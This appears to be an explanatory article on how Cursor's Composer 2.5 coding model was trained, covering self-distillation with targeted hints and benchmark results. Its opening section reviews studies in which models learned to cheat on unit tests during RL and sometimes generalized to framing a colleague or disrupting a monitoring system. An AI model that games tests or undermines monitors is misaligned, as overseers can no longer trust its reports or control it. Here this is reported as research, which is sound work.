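Evidence that learning to cheat leads to wider misbehavior is mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat on unit tests during RL. It became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained four models to imitate more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry and simple functions.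 According to their summary, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, the models cheated in new ways and in some cases became more broadly misaligned. This experiment is weaker evidence about RL because the models learned by imitation.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used RL to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described ways to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end. Their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. In one of the misalignment tests, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a violation by a human colleague to expand its own role.

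Jose and Stastny prevented the rise in misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. One explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break rules in general, while a model with permission to cheat is only following instructions. However, training the model beforehand on documents that presented cheating as acceptable made the misalignment worse.

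Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results when they tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models. Their environments had three loopholes, one of which was to end the program before the tests could run. The models learned of the loopholes either from the prompt or from earlier training on documents. These are some of the most misaligned runs:

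| Model | Source of the loopholes | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitoring system | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |

One or two tests account for most of each average, and they aren't the same tests for every model, so it is hard to see a general turn toward bad behavior in these numbers.

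The experiment closest to Composer 2.5 used the same base model, Kimi K2.5. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and GPT-OSS 120B in varied coding environments without telling either model about any loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and cheated more on new tasks. In one environment, where the task was to reimplement existing functions, they cheated by importing the original library and wrapping it in a little new code, which is much like recovering a deleted feature.

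Both models scored about zero on the tests for wider misbehavior, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test about disrupting a monitoring system, both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also told the models that cheating was evil while continuing to reward it. This produced no wider misbehavior either, which counts against the idea that rewarding a model for breaking a rule is enough to make it misbehave more widely. They suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat.

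Their result for Kimi calls for some caution because RL worked less well on Kimi than on GPT-OSS, and Kimi never discovered how to cheat in SWE-Fixer, a software-repair environment. Both models also became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code.

Nobody has published a test of this kind on Composer 2.5. The Kimi result is mildly reassuring about wider misbehavior, but Cursor's RL was probably far larger, and we don't know how often the model cheated during it. Cheating on other coding tasks is a more realistic concern, and Jain found the finished model copying a known fix from a benchmark project's Git history.

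## Targeted textual feedback: correcting one step of a long task

Many smaller faults hardly affect a model's reward, unlike cheating, which earns reward the model doesn't deserve. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the harness returns a "Tool not found" error. The model then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the rollout earns nearly the same reward as it would have without the mistake. Training on enough rollouts would eventually correct the mistake, but anyone reading the record could point to it at once.

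More rollouts don't help if the model never does the right thing. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The researchers gave a semantic search tool a new parameter that sets how many lines it returns. Their model had learned to call tools during earlier fine-tuning, which didn't include this parameter, and it never used the new format, even with an example in the prompt.

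For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method called targeted textual feedback, which trains the model to write one message of a rollout more like it would have with a hint. Cursor's announcement explains the method in a few paragraphs. A paper by Frans and colleagues at Cursor and UC Berkeley, published six months later, gives a formula and many more details. It says Cursor used "a version of the techniques described here" for Composer 2.5. The paper's experiments all use a much smaller Qwen3 model, so Cursor may have done some things differently for Composer.

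### From a mistake to a correction

Suppose the model starts on the month-end bug by trying to search for "monthly report" with `find_text`, a tool the harness doesn't have. It gets an error, switches to `grep`, a real search tool, and fixes the bug as before. The correction begins after the rollout ends.

The training system first has to choose a message to correct. A program can easily spot a call to a missing tool because the harness returns an error. For faults that produce no error, Frans and colleagues use a language model as a judge to check the rollout against yes-or-no criteria.

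The system then needs a hint. Cursor's example begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists the tools. Frans and colleagues use one fixed hint for each criterion. They test each hint by giving it to the starting model, and keep it only if the average score of the model's responses improves.

The system inserts the hint into a copy of the rollout, right before the faulty message that calls `find_text`. The trainer runs both versions through the model and computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each token of that message. The model is the teacher when its input includes the hint and the student when it doesn't, with the same parameters in both cases.

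Finally, the trainer adjusts the parameters to move the student's probabilities toward the teacher's for that message only. The next time the model reaches a similar point without the hint, it is a little less likely to call `find_text`.

The teacher only assigns probabilities to the tokens of the existing message and never writes a replacement. A computer can process existing tokens all at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. According to Frans and colleagues, the main added computation is one extra pass through the model. Training takes about three times as much computation as a single pass, so this would add about a third to the trainer's work if every rollout needed a correction. It adds no work for the inference servers.

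### Teacher and student

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. It was first used to make a small model behave like a large one, and developers still use it this way. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained compact versions of Qwen and Llama on text written by its large R1 model. In the other common form, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each next token. These contain more information than written text because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely as the one the teacher chose.

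When the teacher writes the text, the training is off-policy, and the student practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. A good teacher rarely calls a missing tool, so its text would contain few examples of Composer's error or of how to recover from it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the corrections apply to the student's own mistakes.

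Cursor's method uses the same model as teacher and student, which makes it on-policy self-distillation. A model usually responds better with useful feedback in its context. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes self-distillation as training the model to keep that improvement without the feedback.

This removes the need for a stronger model, which a developer may not have. It also limits the method, which is best suited to teaching things the model can do when reminded. If Composer can't find a bug even with a hint about where to look, the teacher's probabilities are no better than the student's, and matching them gains nothing.

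Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show how selective such a teacher can be. They asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and it wrote one that included *n*. They then added the feedback "Don't include n" and had the model score the same answer again. The probabilities of only a few tokens in the answer fell, and the rest stayed about the same.

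Cursor's announcement points to this paper and two others for background, according to an outside developer's notes, *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026). Hübotter and colleagues put the feedback in the prompt, next to the question, and use it to correct the entire attempt, whereas Cursor puts the hint at the faulty message and corrects only that message. The difference matters more in long coding tasks than in short answers, because a hint at the start could change hundreds of decisions that were fine.

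### The combined loss

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. Frans and colleagues add a KL term to the usual RL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{t\in F}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid s_t,f_t)\big)$$

*F* is the set of messages that failed a criterion, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the text before message *t*, and *f*<sub>t</sub> is the hint for that message. In the KL term, the first distribution is the student's and the second is the teacher's. The term covers every token in the message, including the model's thinking. The weight λ sets how strongly the hints count relative to the ordinary reward.

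The bar over the second θ means the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by moving the teacher toward the student, and the model would learn to ignore hints.

Cursor only estimated KL divergence for Composer 2's drift penalty, but Frans and colleagues compute it exactly, over the whole vocabulary at each token. They run the whole computation on the trainer, so small numerical differences between the trainer and the inference servers don't affect the correction.

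The hint has two goals that can conflict: improving the chosen behaviour and changing as little else as possible. A reminder about tools, for example, shouldn't affect which file the model opens. Frans and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee either goal, but they limit the side effects in several ways, including putting the hint right before the message and correcting only messages that failed. Any hint shifts the model's probabilities slightly, even when the message is already perfect, so correcting every message would keep changing the model when there was nothing left to correct. Because they correct only failed messages, the KL term disappears once the model meets all the criteria, and only ordinary RL remains.

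They also keep an ordinary reward for each criterion. The hint gets the model to try the new behaviour, and the reward helps it keep and refine that behaviour. In Hübotter and colleagues' basic method, by contrast, the teacher's probabilities replace the reward-based advantages.

Frans and colleagues average the KL term over all the tokens in a rollout, because in very long rollouts with a large divergence, the model is often stuck repeating itself. This averaging fits long tasks less well, since a bad tool call in a rollout of 200,000 tokens gets a tenth of the correction it would get in one of 20,000. Cursor removed a similar division by length from its RL rule for Composer 2, but hasn't said whether it divided by length when training Composer 2.5 with hints.

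### One choice among three tools

Suppose the model is about to search for "monthly report" and chooses among three tools whose names are each a single token. `find_text` is not in the hint's list of existing tools, so the hint sharply lowers the probability of that name.

| Tool | Student | Teacher | Logarithm of teacher ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_text` (doesn't exist) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
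| `grep` | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| `read_file` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The divergence of the student from the teacher is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.85}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.10}\approx 1.49-0.31+0=1.18$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The hint makes almost no difference at the next few tokens, which spell out the search phrase, so the divergence there is close to zero. The correction therefore concentrates on the tool's name, although nobody marked that token as the mistake. Frans and colleagues saw this in their semantic search example, where only the token at which the new format first differs from the old one got a strong signal.

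A model scores each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities, so an update works by raising and lowering scores. Hübotter and colleagues show that lowering this KL divergence amounts to a policy gradient in which every possible token has its own advantage, instead of one shared by the whole rollout. Each token's advantage equals the logarithm in the last column.

The average of the three logarithms, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.18. Each score changes by the student's probability times the gap between that tool's logarithm and the average:

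- `find_text`: 0.60 × (−2.48 + 1.18) = −0.78
- `grep`: 0.30 × (1.04 + 1.18) = +0.67
- `read_file`: 0.10 × (0 + 1.18) = +0.12

If the model could change these three scores directly, a step of size 1 would bring the probabilities to 28%, 60% and 12%. The probability of `read_file` rises slightly above the teacher's at first, but further steps toward the same teacher would bring it back to 10%.

Measured from the teacher's side, the divergence is 0.76 nats. With this measure, each score changes by the teacher's probability minus the student's, which gives −0.55, +0.55 and 0. A step of size 1 moves the student's probabilities to 36%, 54% and 10%.

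The two directions differ far more when the student almost never makes the right choice. Suppose there are only two options, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.1% while the teacher gives it 90%. The score for the right option rises by only 0.009 when measured from the student's side, but by 0.9, about 100 times as much, when measured from the teacher's. Plain RL does worse than either. If the right option earns 1 more reward than the wrong one, its score rises by 0.001 on average. The model tries that option only about once in a thousand attempts, whereas the KL term raises its score slightly at every failure.

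Frans and colleagues measure from the student's side. They report that the other direction and two further variants performed similarly, though they didn't study this in depth.

### Penalties, corrected examples and permanent hints

Cursor had simpler ways to discourage a bad tool call. The same three tools show how these differ from a hint:

| Method | `find_text` | `grep` | `read_file` |
|---|---|---|---|
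| Hint, measured from the student's side | −0.78 | +0.67 | +0.12 |
| Hint, measured from the teacher's side | −0.55 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 for the missing tool | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Imitating a corrected call to `grep` | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

The numbers are again changes in score. Their overall size depends on how heavily a developer weights each method, so the pattern within each row is more informative.

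A penalty in the reward is closest to what Cursor already did, since Composer 2 lost reward for leaving to-do items unfinished. The penalty row averages over many attempts and assumes that nothing else affects the reward. In a real rollout, the penalty would also fall on the valid calls, and it would have to be small compared with the reward for solving the task. A penalty of 0.05 would shrink the changes in that row to a twentieth of their size. The penalty also doesn't indicate which tool to use instead. `grep` gains three times as much as `read_file` only because the student already chose it three times as often, while the teacher prefers `grep` by more than eight to one.

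Supervised training on a corrected message does specify the right tool. A person or a model writes a version that calls `grep`, and the student learns to imitate it. But imitation treats every other token as wrong, so it also lowers the score of `read_file`, a valid tool whose score the teacher would not have lowered. It also lowers the score of every alternative to each word in the corrected message, even where the original wording was just as good. When Frans and colleagues had the model with the hint write the replacements, the share of coding tasks solved fell. They suspect that some of the new messages were worse for the task, and that imitation reinforced the worse behavior.

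In Cursor's own account, the training uses a different set of probabilities for the message the model wrote, and there is no correct output. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* makes the method sound like imitation when it describes the team as using "the correct output to teach the model".

The teacher's probabilities can be wrong too. With the list of tools in its context, the model might choose `grep` when semantic search would have found the code faster. The KL term would still train it toward `grep`, because only the ordinary reward depends on how the search turned out.

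The simplest alternative is to skip the training and leave the hint in the prompt permanently. That takes effect at once, and a developer can undo it just as fast. But Composer's prompt already describes its tools, so Cursor's hint mostly repeats information the model read much earlier. It probably helps because it comes right before the decision. In the product, nobody knows in advance which message will contain a mistake, so the harness would have to repeat the reminder before every message. A 100-token reminder before each of 300 messages would take up 30,000 tokens, 15% of Composer 2.5's context window. Reminders about style or explanations would add to that.

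Training the reminder into the model risks making it memorize a list of tools that later changes. Composer 2's tools varied between training environments, which may have reduced this risk. If Composer 2.5's did too, `find_text` would be present in some rollouts and missing in others, and the only rule that would work in all of them is to check the current list. Varying the tools could also be one reason the model calls missing tools, since a call that fails in one environment may have worked in many others.

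### Coding style and communication

Cursor says it applied the method to behaviours ranging "from coding style to model communication", but the only example it explains is a bad tool call. Communication and style are harder to correct because the harness returns no error for a confusing paragraph.

Frans and colleagues show how Cursor might have done this. They wrote yes-or-no criteria for the agent's final message, such as whether it describes the user's problem or includes a table. Other criteria concerned bold text, the commands the agent had run and suggestions for further work. Each criterion had a fixed hint. A judge model checked each message, and the hints for the criteria it failed were added to the teacher's context. The researchers chose the criteria to test the method, some because they might conflict, so the criteria don't show what Cursor wanted from Composer 2.5.

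Correcting a paragraph also works less directly than correcting a tool's name. Suppose the model ends its work on the month-end bug with "Changed `<` to `<=` and dropped the old patch, tests green." Given a hint to begin with what the user will notice, the teacher might assign a higher probability to "The" than to "Changed" as the first word, as in "The monthly report now includes the last day". From the second word on, the teacher is continuing a sentence that already starts with "Changed", so its probabilities no longer describe the better message.

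The first correction therefore mostly affects the opening. Once the model starts writing "The monthly report", new rollouts contain that opening, and later corrections can improve what follows. Because the model trains only on its own text, it learns the better message piece by piece over many rollouts, whereas a supervised example would show it the whole message at once.

Including the model's thinking in the correction should help here. A model that has learned to think "I should start with what changed for the user" can apply that thought to the whole message. Frans and colleagues found that leaving the thinking out made the model swing between criteria, improving on some while getting worse on others.

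A judge's mistakes could do more damage than a noisy reward. If the judge wrongly fails clear but short explanations, the same hint trains the model to write longer ones every time, so the errors don't average out. Keeping the ordinary reward doesn't prevent this if it comes from the same judge.

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is more pleasant to work with, but gives no measurements of the model's communication and says that existing benchmarks don't capture such qualities well. Some of Cursor's own tests come closer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, they measured how Composer 2 handled ambiguous requests and interruptions, how well it followed instructions, whether it held back from editing when the user had only asked a question, and the quality of its code and comments. The Composer 2.5 announcement doesn't include scores on any of these.

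### What Cursor hasn't disclosed

In May 2026, *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* called the source of the hints the most important open question for anyone trying to copy the method, and listed the direction of the KL term as unknown. The November paper answers both questions for the Qwen3 experiments, which used fixed hints and measured the divergence from the student's side. The example in Cursor's announcement, "Reminder: Available tools…", fits the use of fixed hints because it reads like a template that a program completes with the current list. Cursor hasn't confirmed either answer for Composer 2.5.

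Cursor also hasn't published the weight of the KL term, and training is sensitive to it. In the Qwen3 experiments, too high a weight improved style quickly but then ruined both style and coding, while a low weight was stable but slower. Cursor hasn't said how it chose which messages to correct, how many criteria it used, or what share of rollouts got a hint, so the method could have shaped most of Composer 2.5's RL run or affected only a few habits.

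Cursor hasn't published a comparison of Composer 2.5 with a version trained without hints. The compute and the training tasks also changed between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so users who find the new model's explanations clearer can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the hints.

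## What published experiments show about learning from hints

Apart from the Qwen3 experiments by Frans and colleagues, the public evidence comes from tests of closely related methods. Most of these methods did better than ordinary RL or imitation, but some damaged the model's reasoning or collapsed partway through training.

### From context distillation to self-distillation

Context distillation is an off-policy training method that dates from about 2022. It gives a model helpful instructions or examples, collects the model's answers, and trains the model to write the same answers without the help.

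On-policy distillation from a separate teacher can take much less compute than RL. According to Hugging Face, Qwen's developers reported that for their small models it used about a tenth of the GPU hours of RL and gave better results. The difficulty is finding a teacher. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained its own teachers, using RL to produce an expert for each domain, and then distilled them into a single model.

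The three papers Cursor cites as background, all from January 2026, combined the two techniques by using one model in both roles. They are a paper by Hübotter and colleagues, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues.

| Paper | Extra information for the teacher | Student and task | Compared with | Result |
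|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Test errors and the model's own correct solutions | Qwen3-8B, programming contests | GRPO | 48.8% against 41.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution | Qwen3-8B, competition math | GRPO | 64.8% against 64.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution | Qwen3-8B, competition math | Imitation | 64.8% against 59.8% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | An expert's example answer | Qwen2.5-7B, facts about disasters in 2025 | Imitation | 89% against 80% |

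The programming result is the most relevant to Cursor, and Hübotter and colleagues tested what caused it. Their teacher had more information than GRPO uses and gave each token separate credit. To separate the two effects, they averaged the credit over each attempt, so that every token got the same amount, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, and separate credit for each token did better still. Composer's reminder about tools adds little to the prompt, so its benefit would have to come mostly from the more precise credit.

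The type of information the teacher got also mattered. After 60 training steps, students scored 39.9% when their teachers got only error messages and 48.3% when the teachers also got the model's own correct solutions. The hints Cursor has described are closer to the error messages.

In a separate test, Hübotter and colleagues trained models to choose the right tool call for a request, a task close to Cursor's own example. The teacher received a successful attempt when one was available. After five hours of training, self-distillation showed no clear advantage over GRPO. Qwen3-8B scored 68.5% with self-distillation and 67.7% with GRPO, while Olmo3-7B scored 62.1% with self-distillation and 65.0% with GRPO.

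Zhao and colleagues' 64.8% is the score of their best checkpoint. By step 100, the model had slipped to 63.4%, just below GRPO's best. The main benefit was less computation, since self-distillation needed one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Cursor can't save much computation this way, because it still needs complete rollouts to calculate the ordinary reward.

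Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a similar range and links it to Cursor's need for a huge computing cluster. That link is doubtful, because the extra computation and time go largely to generating rollouts, which Cursor's RL does with or without hints.

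Self-distillation also seems to harm a model's other abilities less than imitation does. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills one after another. With imitation, the model lost each skill once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation it kept all three. This would be useful to Cursor, which wants to change how Composer explains its work without making it worse at coding.

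### Reminders for coding agents

Contest problems and math questions call for one answer, while Cursor's tasks can take hundreds of tool calls. In the published experiment closest to Cursor's setting, *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to repair real software and allowed up to 200 turns per task in testing.

After a failed attempt, their system adds two kinds of reminder to the teacher's input. A global reminder gives general guidance based on the final test results and stays in the input for the whole attempt. A local reminder addresses one tool result, such as an error the model overlooked, and applies only to the next message. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities throughout the failed attempt. It also learns to imitate its own successful attempts, for which no reminders are added.

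| Training so far | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Imitating coding solutions | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Practice in following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| Distilling reminders | 47.9% | 55.9% |

These are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with no reminders during the test. Luo and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points for the smaller model, but that includes the two earlier stages. The distillation stage added 6.3 points, some of which came from imitating successful attempts. When the researchers dropped the imitation and distilled every attempt, the model reached 46.0%, so distillation alone added about 4.4 points. The main results don't include a model trained with RL on the same tasks, which might have gained as much.

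The experiment also suggests that training can replace a permanent reminder. After the 4B model had practiced following reminders, but before distillation, adding them during the test raised its score by 4.9 points, to about 46.5%. The distilled model scored slightly higher than that without reminders. Local reminders generally helped more than global ones, which supports Cursor's choice to put the hint right before the faulty message.

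The method works only if the teacher follows the reminder. The original 4B model did so only 45.8% of the time, and practice raised this to 77.1%. Skipping the practice lowered the final score by 3.6 points. Composer 2.5 is a far larger model and probably needed less preparation, though Cursor hasn't published how often it follows a hint.

*Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework*, an outside attempt to reproduce Cursor's own method, hasn't produced results. The project planned to trigger fixed hints from tool errors but postponed that part, partly because such hints would test only the easy case and reveal little about style or communication.

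### Shorter and overconfident reasoning

A teacher with the solution in its input gives low probabilities to phrases like "Wait, let me check that," because there is little need to check. The student learns to leave them out, even though it has to work without the solution and may still need to check.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that in math experiments with Qwen3, OLMo and a compact DeepSeek model, self-distillation could suppress expressions of uncertainty and make the models worse at reasoning.

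*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested the effect more directly. The researchers told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, then trained it on 800 of its own correct solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the drops amount to two and four problems. The models also learned by imitation, not on-policy. The result makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't show how large the effect would be in Cursor's method.

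Shorter reasoning can also be more accurate. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, self-distillation produced answers less than a third as long on average as GRPO's, usually with higher accuracy. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times and got the answer wrong. The self-distilled model answered correctly in 764 tokens. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* reports 57% to 59% fewer tokens on a set of math problems, with accuracy up by 9 to 16 points. That method used no correct answers, which fits the idea that the harm comes from showing the teacher a solution.

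Hints may do more harm to models that already reason well. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) compared 16 kinds of teacher information on three sets of multi-step tasks: household chores in a text game, work in simulated apps, and customer service for a shop. Detailed records of successful attempts usually helped most. But for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, adding another model's reasoning to a record of that model's actions and their results lowered the score on the first two sets. On customer service, adding either results or reasoning to the list of actions lowered the score even more. The model could already solve 88.9% of those tasks within four attempts, so it had less room to improve and more existing ability that the added information could disrupt.

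Zhao and colleagues noticed that the hinted and unhinted models disagreed most about stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, and less about the mathematics. As a remedy, they capped how much any one possible token could add to the loss. Training on Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable with the cap, but the score collapsed without it.

Researchers still disagreed about the cause in November 2026. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes informed teachers as "thinking switches", which would mean they mostly change how much a student reasons. If so, even a hint that seems harmless could affect how long Composer thinks. Cursor would have had to watch for this because its correction includes the thinking.

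### Teachers that drift with the student

The teacher can stay fixed during training or change along with the student. Using the student's current weights for the teacher is simple, but the student's target then keeps changing.

Suppose a hint to be brief triples the odds of a short answer. If the student starts out giving short answers 50% of the time, the teacher, which sees the hint, gives them 75% of the time. Once the student reaches 75%, the same hint puts the teacher at 90%, and once the student reaches 90%, the teacher is at 96%. The student keeps getting briefer even if 75% was about right. A teacher frozen at the start would have stayed at 75%.

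Hübotter and colleagues compared four arrangements on programming problems:

| Teacher | Best score | Average score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's current weights | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Starting weights | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Slow-moving average of the student's weights | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Blend of the current and starting teachers | 50.6% | 45.6% |

The run in which the teacher used the student's current weights eventually diverged. Luo and colleagues also got their worst result when the teacher and student shared weights. They got their best result by copying the student's weights to the teacher four times during training. A frozen teacher did less well, perhaps because its guidance no longer suited the situations the student reached.

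Frans and colleagues use the student's current weights for the teacher, which did worst in both comparisons. Correcting only failed messages should help, since the hint in the example would stop applying once the answers were short enough. The ordinary reward also still penalizes changes that make the model worse at its tasks. These differences may be enough to prevent a collapse, but neither comparison tested them.

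Zou and colleagues used shared weights and still got gains in most of their experiments. However, they report each run's best three consecutive checkpoints, which could hide a later decline.

### Hints that give away the answer

A hint can make the teacher much better without giving the student anything it can learn. Suppose the model is about to search for the cause of the month-end bug, and the hint names the file with the old patch. The teacher will favor opening that file at once. Without the hint, the student can't identify the file before searching, so it learns to skip the search and guess.

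Zou and colleagues saw teachers take such shortcuts. In the text game, a teacher could copy the last action from a successful attempt without doing the earlier steps. In customer service, it could read off the answer without updating the shop's database.

This makes it risky to choose hints by how much they improve the teacher. In the simulated apps, that improvement predicted the student's gains well, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.96. In the text game, the correlation was 0.46 for one model and negative for the other two, down to −0.56. Frans and colleagues use much the same check, keeping only hints that raise the model's average score. The check is probably safe for a list of tools, which contains no answer to any particular task, but would be less safe if Cursor had a model write a new hint for each mistake.

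Zou and colleagues propose checking whether a hint acts on the mistakes themselves. For a step in which the student wrote *n* tokens, they calculate

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_S(y_t)}{\pi_T(y_t)}\right)$$

where π<sub>S</sub> and π<sub>T</sub> are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token *y*<sub>t</sub>. A large *d* means that the hint makes the student's own words much less likely. They subtract the average *d* at the same step in attempts at the same task, then average the result over all the steps that a judge model marked as errors.

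If a ten-token message calls the missing tool `find_text`, and the hint lowers the probability of that name from 60% to 5% without changing the probabilities of the other nine tokens, *d* is 2.48/10, or about 0.25. If the average at that step is 0.05, the difference is 0.20, so the hint is well aimed. This measure correlated positively with the student's gains for all three models on all three sets of tasks, though the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94.

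Other researchers restrict what the teacher gets. Luo and colleagues discard reminders that reveal the correct patch. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching, the teacher gets an outline of the searches from another attempt, but not the search results or the final answer.

Students can also pick up wording that refers to the hint. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. That fix would not suit Cursor well, because a correction to Composer's explanations has to start with the opening words. Frans and colleagues' criteria could catch such phrases instead, if one criterion covered the problem.

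### How far the results apply to Composer 2.5

The experiments make it likely that hints changed the specific behaviors Cursor targeted. They are a poor guide to how much the hints improved Composer's coding, because most of the measured gains come from teachers that were given solutions, test results or whole successful attempts. A reminder of the available tools contains much less information.

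A model has to use hints well before it can teach itself, and larger models are usually better at this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with imitation, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by 4 and 7 points. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar trend when comparing self-distillation with GRPO. In math tests by Zhao and colleagues, however, self-distillation's lead over GRPO shrank from 5.7 points for the smallest model to 0.8 for the largest. Composer is far larger than any model in these tests, so it should be good at teaching itself, but it may also have fewer mistakes left to correct.

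Zhao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on answers of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. They suggest that once a student has written a long passage, the teacher mostly continues along the same lines as the student, whatever extra information it has. A hint at the start of a 200,000-token rollout would probably have little effect by the end. Cursor avoids this by placing the hint next to the mistake. Correcting one message should also do less damage to the rest of the model's reasoning than correcting a whole answer, though no one has published that comparison for rollouts as long as Composer's.

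**Combination with RL.** Cursor adds hints to ordinary RL, while many of these experiments use hints instead of RL. Hübotter and colleagues tried a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO. It helped their smallest model but did slightly worse than self-distillation alone on Qwen3-8B. Zou and colleagues found that a mixture could beat GRPO alone on multi-step tasks, which are closer to Composer's work. They got their best results by giving the teacher complete successful attempts, and short hints helped less.

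Published experiments disagree about which direction of the KL term works better, so Cursor would have had to test the setting on Composer itself. On one math test, Zhao and colleagues got 43.9% after 50 steps when measuring from the teacher's side and 37.5% from the student's side. On software repairs, Luo and colleagues got 47.9% from the student's side and 46.7% from the teacher's. Frans and colleagues found little difference.

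## May to December 2026: how the finished model tested

Cursor published test results only for the finished model, alongside those for Composer 2. Composer 2.5 did better on all three tests.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |

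Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI that Cursor compared. Cursor took the scores on the two public tests from Anthropic and OpenAI. The CursorBench row shows both models at high effort settings. At default settings, Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2%, slightly below Composer 2.5.

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, and tests check the result. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent gets a public project as it was before its developers fixed a bug, and has to fix that bug itself. Terminal-Bench is fairly small, with 89 tasks in the full version 2.1 set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On a set of that size, Composer's gain of 7.6 points amounts to about seven tasks.

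### CursorBench as evidence

The largest gain is 11 points, on CursorBench. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tasks come from Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request a Cursor engineer gave the agent. The requests are often ambiguous, and the work usually spans several files.

Comparing Composer 2.5's 63.2% on CursorBench with the 61.3% that Composer 2 scored in March understates the improvement, because the test had changed. Cursor's changelog describes version 3.0 as a set of edits, refactoring jobs and bug fixes. Version 3.1 added problems that involve understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and it changed how some of the edits were graded. The same Composer 2 model scored 9 points lower on 3.1 than it had in March.

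CursorBench's tasks are private, so an agent can't find their solutions on the internet, which is an advantage over the public tests. However, only Cursor can run CursorBench, and outside trackers such as Epoch AI copy the scores from Cursor's leaderboard. Composer also trained in Cursor's harness on work much like the test. The test is therefore fair as a measure of how well Composer serves Cursor's customers, but less fair as a comparison with other companies' models.

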